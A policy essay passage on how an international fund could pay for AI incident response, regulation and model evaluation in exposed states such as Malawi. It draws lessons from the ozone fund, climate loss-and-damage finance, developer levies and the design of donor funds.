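| Outside check | Air samples | Occasional assessments | None required; voluntary reviews since 2016 |
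| Other explanations | Trade bans, cheap substitutes | Faster trade benefits the country itself | Poor coordination, loss of staff, no penalty |

The agreement with guaranteed money has the best record, and the one with no money has the worst. Three cases cannot prove that money made the difference, because the duties were not equally hard. Replacing a chemical in a few thousand factories is easier than building a public health system. But the African states that missed the health deadline named lack of money and staff among their main reasons, and Russia closed its plants only after donors had agreed to help. Both facts fit the view that complying with an agreement costs much more than signing it.

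### How far this carries over to AI

Frontier AI resembles the ozone problem mainly in having few producers. A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and even fewer build frontier models, so rules for producers can achieve a great deal.

A refrigerator factory had to switch to hydrocarbons only once, but a hospital that has tested its chatbot may have to test it again after the next update. The ozone fund could also measure progress in kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas AI evaluators have no such unit and no settled method for deciding that a model is safe enough. A fund that paid for each completed test would probably end up paying for many easy ones.

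AI compliance has no independent measurement comparable to the air samples that exposed the CFC-11 emissions either. If a regulator in Malawi reports that it has checked every medical chatbot in the country, nobody abroad can verify that by measurement. The customs figures show that unchecked reports can be unreliable.

Trade bans would also be hard to copy. The ban in the ozone treaty worked partly because countries outside the treaty had few other places to buy. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell advanced models to countries that stayed out. But in Malawi, for example, that would punish a government that threatens nobody by depriving clinics of tools, and the clinics could download a Chinese model instead.

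Bargaining power may be the most important difference. Rich countries offered extra money in 1990 because China and India could have undone the ozone treaty. Most exposed states cannot do that to an AI agreement. Donors have some reason to want incident reports from these states, but they can do without Malawi's signature more easily than they could do without China's. Supporters of a resilience fund can therefore cite the ozone precedent as evidence that such a fund can work, but not that donors have the same reason to pay for one.

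### Which design fits which task

Funding only incremental costs suits AI duties best where salaries are the main expense, but even there the approach needs a change. In the illustrative budget, half of each response team's $1 million pays for ten staff. If Malawi already employed four of the ten, its incremental cost would be $0.8 million. A neighbour that had hired nobody would get the full $1 million, so Malawi would get $200,000 a year less because it had started early. The fund could avoid this by paying a standard grant for a team of a given size. It would still need to require governments to keep the staff they already pay. Otherwise, Malawi could dismiss its four and let donors pay for replacements.

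Guaranteed grants on the ozone model fit incident response best, together with a short list of required abilities like the one in the health regulations. The fund should allocate the money in advance rather than by competition, because the countries with the weakest teams are the most likely to lose. The duty should also start early, because a fraud method or a fault in an AI model that goes unreported in Malawi can reach Zambia the same week, whereas a country that delays a customs reform mostly hurts its own traders.

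The trade agreement's categories would suit regulation, provided that they come with real money. Malawi could name a contact point at once (Category A) and start requiring suppliers to give notice of updates in two years (Category B). The duty to judge whether a developer's tests were good enough would belong in Category C and begin a year after the fund had paid for engineers and the government had hired them. Because this duty would not begin until after the money arrived, donors would have a reason to pay on time.

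A resilience fund should not copy the trade agreement's open-ended extensions, because a government could then keep its regulator weak to stay exempt. A rule for today's AI models may also be obsolete by 2029, whereas a single window for customs documents will still be useful in 2040. One extension of perhaps two years seems reasonable. After that, an expert group should decide whether the country needs more help, a regional regulator or a simpler duty.

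Evaluation fits none of the three designs well. Nobody can calculate the incremental cost of adequate testing until testers agree on what counts as adequate, and requiring every state to test models would repeat the mistake made in the health regulations, which demanded a capacity that most countries could not build. A fixed budget for shared regional centres makes more sense. Each state's duty could then be small, such as sending the centre a list of the AI systems its hospitals use and acting on the centre's test results. Once evaluators agree on a method for one kind of system, such as medical chatbots in a given language, the fund could start paying the incremental cost of that test, as under the ozone rules.

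All of this depends on somebody checking. After Ebola, the WHO introduced voluntary reviews in which outside experts visit a country and score its capacities. A resilience fund could make similar visits a condition of its grants. A cheaper way to test response teams would be for an inspector to phone the national contact point at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, report a simulated chatbot failure and time how long the team takes to warn the clinics. The drill would not reveal whether the government hides real incidents, so the fund could also compare the country's reports with developers' records and ask about any failure that appears in only one of them.

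## Could the money be raised, and would it reach the states that need it?

An inspector can phone a response team at 3 a.m. for almost nothing, but the team's salaries have to be paid every year. The cheaper version of the illustrative resilience budget is $144 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of the about $212 billion that the main donor countries spent on development aid in 2024.

But aid fell by 7.1% in real terms in 2024, and in mid-2025 the OECD expected it to fall by another 9–17% that year. Even a 9% fall would be a loss of about $19 billion, more than 130 times the resilience budget. A development minister who has just cut grants to rural clinics will find it hard to defend a new fund for AI testers.

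Governments are also tempted to let others pay. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain that each government and company tends to spend too little on AI safety because everyone benefits from it, including those who contributed nothing. They note that a powerful state may still provide a public good without help because it gains enough itself. A rich country could easily afford $144 million a year, but it would probably favour tests and standards that suited its own companies.

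### Who would pay, and what they would get for it

| Source | Who decides | How steady it is | What influence it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledges | Each donor government | Poor, because a new government can cut a pledge | Large donors shape priorities and can leave |
| Assessed contributions | Member states, which agree a budget and a scale of shares | Good on paper, but some states pay late | No extra votes, though a large payer can withhold money |
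| Levy on developers | Governments, or the companies if it is voluntary | Rises and falls with AI investment | Little if a law sets it, a lot if companies can stop paying |
| Philanthropy | A foundation's trustees | Quick to start, rarely permanent | The foundation chooses the subject and may sit on the board |

Voluntary pledges are the usual way to raise this kind of money, and the UN's Global Fund for AI would depend heavily on them. But donors can cut even signed pledges. Palmuu's *Loss & Damage Fund* (2026) reports that Britain halved its pledge to the Green Climate Fund in 2026, which one campaigner said broke a signed agreement. Pledges can also come from unexpected donors. Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million* lists the United Arab Emirates, which counts as a developing country in climate talks, first among contributors to the UN's climate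 disaster fund, with $100 million.

Assessed contributions are payments that countries owe as members of an organisation. The UN sets each country's share of its regular budget by its capacity to pay. No country pays more than 22%, and none of the least developed countries pays more than 0.01%. On that scale, the United States would owe about $32 million a year towards the cheaper resilience budget, China about $29 million and Malawi at most $14,400. Using this scale would avoid a long argument over whether China should pay or receive money, because China is already the second-largest contributor under it. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund uses the UN scale to divide its costs among developed countries.

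It would be hard to get states to accept the duty and then pay on time. The United States, for example, has built up large arrears at the UN. A member that owes two years' dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but that is a weak threat against a country with a veto in the Security Council.

Exposed states should also check what the assessed money covers. The IAEA, which Støre offered as a model, pays for its inspections mostly from assessed contributions, but its technical help for developing members relies on voluntary payments towards an agreed target. An AI agency funded the same way would have a secure budget for inspectors in California, while the response team in Lilongwe would depend on donors.

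Philanthropy could start sooner than any of this, because a foundation could pay $10 million a year for the first ten response teams without asking a parliament. *Financing the AI Triad*, a white paper by Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) for Oxford's AI governance initiative, records that foundations, governments and technology companies launched Current AI in Paris in 2025 with $400 million for public datasets and open-source tools. But Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support for independent AI assessors unpredictable and too small. Foundations also tend to get a place in policy discussions. According to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), the council, which advises the continent's governments, has 15 members. Seven are ministers, and the others include the Gates Foundation's director for Africa and executives from Google, Microsoft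 and Orange.

### A levy on frontier developers

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. A 0.1% levy on that sum would raise about $725 million.

| Rate | Yearly yield | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $145 million | The cheaper resilience budget |
| 0.05% | $363 million | The rate in Koivula and Tlaie's plan |
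| 0.1% | $725 million | Five times the cheaper resilience budget |
| 0.41% | $3 billion | Guterres's one-off target for the UN's Global Fund for AI |

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that frontier developers each put about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common AI Assessment Fund. At the time that meant roughly $10–50 million per company, similar to what large listed American companies pay their auditors. The fund, rather than the developer, would choose and pay the people who assess each model. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding companies together and provide the first money.

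The plan would pay for assessments of general-purpose models wherever they are used, so it contains nothing specifically for Malawi. Its managers could change that at modest cost. The four regional test centres in the illustrative budget would cost $60 million a year, about a sixth of what a 0.05% levy would raise. The larger weakness is that companies would join voluntarily, which makes the fund easy to start but means a developer that disliked the assessors could stop contributing.

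The $725 billion is also an imperfect base for a levy because it includes Amazon's warehouses and leaves out every Chinese company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so a levy on capital spending would fall mainly on the companies that own the data centres. A levy on revenue from AI models would reach the developers more directly, but officials would have to decide how much of Google's revenue comes from AI.

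The yield would also vary a great deal. The same four companies invested about $410 billion in 2025, so a 0.1% levy would have raised $315 million less that year. Spending could fall just as quickly. The Adaptation Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, had this problem with its 2% share of certain carbon credits. According to Velasco and colleagues, the decline of the carbon market made the fund's income unpredictable, and the fund came to rely more on voluntary contributions.

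Those contributions have been disappointing. By 17 November 2026, governments had announced about $50 million in new pledges at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Earth Today* (2026). The Adaptation Fund wants at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029, or $300 million a year, so the new pledges would cover about two months of its target. It now hopes to receive 5% of the proceeds from a newer kind of carbon credit. An AI fund financed by a levy would need to save much of its income in the boom years.

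### Why a small levy would be hard to collect

For companies of this size, 0.1% is a trivial cost. But the four companies are American, so Washington would have to impose the levy or let others collect it. Trump has refused to join any global scheme for controlling AI, and his government also opposes foreign taxes on American technology companies. In June 2025 he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada cancelled the tax a day before the first payments were due. Few exposed states could resist pressure that Canada could not.

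China would have to charge its own developers too. Otherwise, American companies would complain, with some reason, that the charge gave their Chinese rivals an advantage. Any government that collected the money would also be under pressure to spend it at home.

A fee might be easier to defend than a tax. Since 1992 the US drug regulator has charged companies for reviewing new medicines, and a full application now costs more than $4 million. If a group of large markets charged $5 million to examine each new frontier model, and developers released 30 models a year, the group would collect $150 million a year. It would have to spend some of this on the examinations, and its members would have to agree to send a share to exposed states. But the group would not need a vote in Congress, and developers would get access to several markets in return.

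### The $60 billion Africa AI Fund

African leaders backed a $60 billion fund at the Kigali summit in April 2025. It was supposed to help create 500,000 jobs a year and lift 11 million people out of poverty by 2030, according to Katusiime's *Kigali AI Summit backs $60bn fund*. News Ghana's *Africa to Launch US$60 Billion AI Fund* reported that the money would come from governments, companies and philanthropists.

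Fifty-two countries signed the declaration without specifying how much each would contribute. By January 2026 there was still no binding formula, public timetable or division of the cost between governments, development banks and investors, according to News Ghana. Many of the governments had little to give. Public debt in Africa averaged 66% of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it.

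The plan has since shrunk. In March 2026 the Africa AI Council proposed an "AI Fund for Africa". The headline of THD's *Afrique : un fonds de 2,5 milliards de dollars envisagé* puts it at $2.5 billion, about 4% of the original sum. The parts THD lists add up to only $1 billion: $500 million to invest in other AI funds, $200 million for co-investment, $200 million for innovation competitions and $100 million for technical assistance. THD's editor sits on the council, so the site should know the plan well. The list includes nothing for regulators or incident response, and no contributor seems to have committed money to either version.

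A separate programme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, has made more progress. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched it in February 2026, and by October they were preparing to start in five countries, with 20 planned by the end of 2027. They hope to mobilise $1 billion a year for ten years. However, the initiative mostly coordinates money that governments, banks and investors already have, according to iAfrica's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*. In the bank's account, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*, its vice-president Solomon Quaynor calls productivity a key measure of AI's promise, but an emergency team that prevents a disaster would do badly on that measure.

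### The climate fund that has yet to pay anyone

The UN's Fund for responding to Loss and Damage exists to help developing countries cope with climate disasters. Developing countries fought hard for it, and they hold a majority on its board. It has money, but very little compared with what countries have requested.

| Stage | Amount | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by 119 countries | $2.8 billion | July 2026 |
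| Pledged by 27 contributors | $822 million | May 2026 |
| Under signed agreements | $592 million | May 2026 |
| Paid in | $456 million | May 2026 |
| Set aside for the start-up phase | $342 million | July 2026 |
| Disbursed | $0 | November 2026 |

The May figures come from Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action* (2026) and the July figures from the fund's statement, EIN Presswire's *The FRLD Board Concludes Ninth Meeting, Advances Resource Mobilization* (2026). Only 55% of the pledged money had arrived by May, and some contributors had agreed to pay as late as 2028. New pledges have almost stopped, with the total growing by $33 million after July 2025, when it stood at $789 million, according to Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap*. The fund's co-chairs have warned that it could run out of money by the end of 2027, Palmuu reports,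 yet developed countries on the board rejected a pledging event in 2026. At COP31 in November, rich and poor countries still disagreed about how large and predictable the funding should be, according to Hong's *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (2026).

Lack of money does not explain all of the delay. Governments agreed to create the fund in 2022, but it invited its first proposals only in November 2025, according to Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026). Almost 100 of the 176 requests arrived on the last day, 15 June 2026. Four requests, from Haiti, Ivory Coast, Jamaica and Nigeria, were ready for the board in July. Together they would have taken about 30% of the $250 million then available, and a campaigner told Dawn that the board hesitated to commit so much before seeing the rest. The board postponed its first approvals until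 December 2026.

Floods in Nepal in August 2026 killed more than 1,400 people, and the government asked for help on 31 August. The board held its first emergency meeting 52 days later, on 22 October, and set aside $20 million. That is less than 0.5% of what Nepal expects to spend on reconstruction, according to Khaleej Times' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million for Nepal* (2026). Nepal still had to submit a full proposal, and the European Union's board member insisted that the decision set no precedent. The United States had separately announced $31 million for flood recovery in September.

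The fund's managers can fairly reply that it was never meant for emergency relief. "We are not an emergency response fund," its co-chair Camila Minerva Rodriguez Tavarez said in AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026). The managers of a resilience fund for AI could not say the same, because incident response is one of its main purposes.

Climate funds can also grow. The Green Climate Fund reported more than $3 billion in financing in 2026, its second record year in a row, and credited its reforms (*GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year*, 2026). But it approved its first projects in 2015, so reaching that scale took more than a decade.

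### What Oxford found in nine funds

Velasco and colleagues looked for features that successful funds share. They reviewed how health, climate, infrastructure and technology funds work, then compared nine of them, including Gavi, the Green Climate Fund and the Adaptation Fund. They chose funds that differed as much as possible, on the reasoning that a feature found in very different successful funds might also help in AI. Five features stood out:

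- **Shared control.** Independent experts review proposals, and no contributor has more than 20% of the votes.
- **Local ownership.** Each country writes its own plan, and outside money speeds it up.
- **Predictable money.** Donors commit for three to five years, and the fund keeps a year's spending in reserve.
- **Measured results.** The fund uses a few clear indicators and revises them as evidence comes in.
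- **Protection against abuse.** Auditors make random checks, and the fund protects whistleblowers.

They also warn that companies that profit from the spending can gain too much control over a fund, and that a fund with few donors can end up following those donors' priorities. In one round of the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, 50 donors provided 92% of the money. In Liberia, indicators chosen by donors displaced local health targets.

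These are sensible rules, but the comparison is weak evidence for them. Velasco and colleagues describe each fund in short phrases, such as "donor dominance", without scoring it. They criticise the Global Fund for donor dominance but also count it as a success, because AIDS deaths in the countries it supports fell by 73% between 2002 and 2023. They are equally critical of the Green Climate Fund's rigid strategy and centralised decisions, but that fund has just had its record year. All nine funds were still operating, so the comparison cannot show whether funds that collapsed had the same features.

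The paper presents its findings as hypotheses that nobody has tested on AI. It is also about paying for data, algorithms and computing power, and covers little about safety. It suggests that a fund's design may matter more than its size. The loss and damage fund makes this doubtful, because giving developing countries a majority on its board has not persuaded rich countries to fill it.

### Getting the money to people who can use it

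A resilience fund could pay its recovery advances quickly only if it settled the terms before an emergency. Gavi has a reserve of up to $500 million for buying vaccines quickly in an outbreak. An AI fund could prepare in a similar way by agreeing with each state on who confirms an incident, how much the fund pays and into which account. If it capped the advance at $250,000, the $20 million recovery reserve could cover 80 incidents a year. The response team would need no approval because it would already be on salary.

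Ordinary grants are slow partly because applications are hard to write, and the usual remedy is another grant to help countries apply. The Green Climate Fund, for example, is giving the Philippines $6.78 million to strengthen its institutions and prepare projects that can attract more climate finance, according to Daily Tribune's *DOF rolls out $6.8M climate funding program* (2026). That is almost twice what an exposed state would receive in a year from the cheaper resilience budget, so an AI fund could not afford to do the same. The fund could instead keep the application form for its standard response-team grant short enough for one official to complete.

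Donors' conditions cause a different kind of delay, especially when each donor wants its own reports. A single list of conditions, attached to a plan that the country wrote, would prevent most of this delay. Velasco and colleagues propose 12 months of funding at first, with more after a review. That suits a pilot project, but few engineers would leave a bank in Blantyre for a job with one year of funding. The yearly review should therefore decide funding for equipment and training, but not for salaries.

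Corruption is a fair worry. More than 90% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa score below the world average on Transparency International's index, and opaque contracts and stalled projects have wasted billions of dollars meant for digital systems, News Ghana reports. The index measures perceptions, so it is weak evidence about any particular ministry. Velasco and colleagues recommend publishing contracts within 72 hours, competitive bidding and random audits. These measures matter most for large purchases such as data centres. Abu Dhabi's development fund also plans to check its construction projects by satellite, according to Khaleej Times. Auditors can check whether anyone works at an incident desk, which satellites can't show, by visiting unannounced and comparing the people there with the payroll.

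An office free of corruption can still lose its staff, a problem Malawi has faced before. From 2004, donors helped its government train more health workers and raise pay by 52% in the professions with the worst shortages. The number of workers in those professions rose by about half in five years, though nobody can say how much of that came from the pay and how much from the training. The risk is that the raises end when the grant does. A regional employer could reduce that risk by offering engineers a career that does not depend on one ministry's budget.

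Money could also compromise the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there. AI evaluators can have similar conflicts of interest if they own shares in a developer, depend on one company for most of their work or hope to be hired by it. Pooling the money deals with direct payments from developers to evaluators. For the other conflicts, Koivula and Tlaie want clear rules on who counts as independent, regular rotation of evaluators, and a protected way to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

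Rotation requires more than one assessor, and an exposed region may have only one test centre. The four regional centres could solve this by exchanging work. The African centre would test a developer's medical chatbots for two or three years, then hand the developer to the Caribbean centre and keep only the parts of the test that require Chichewa.
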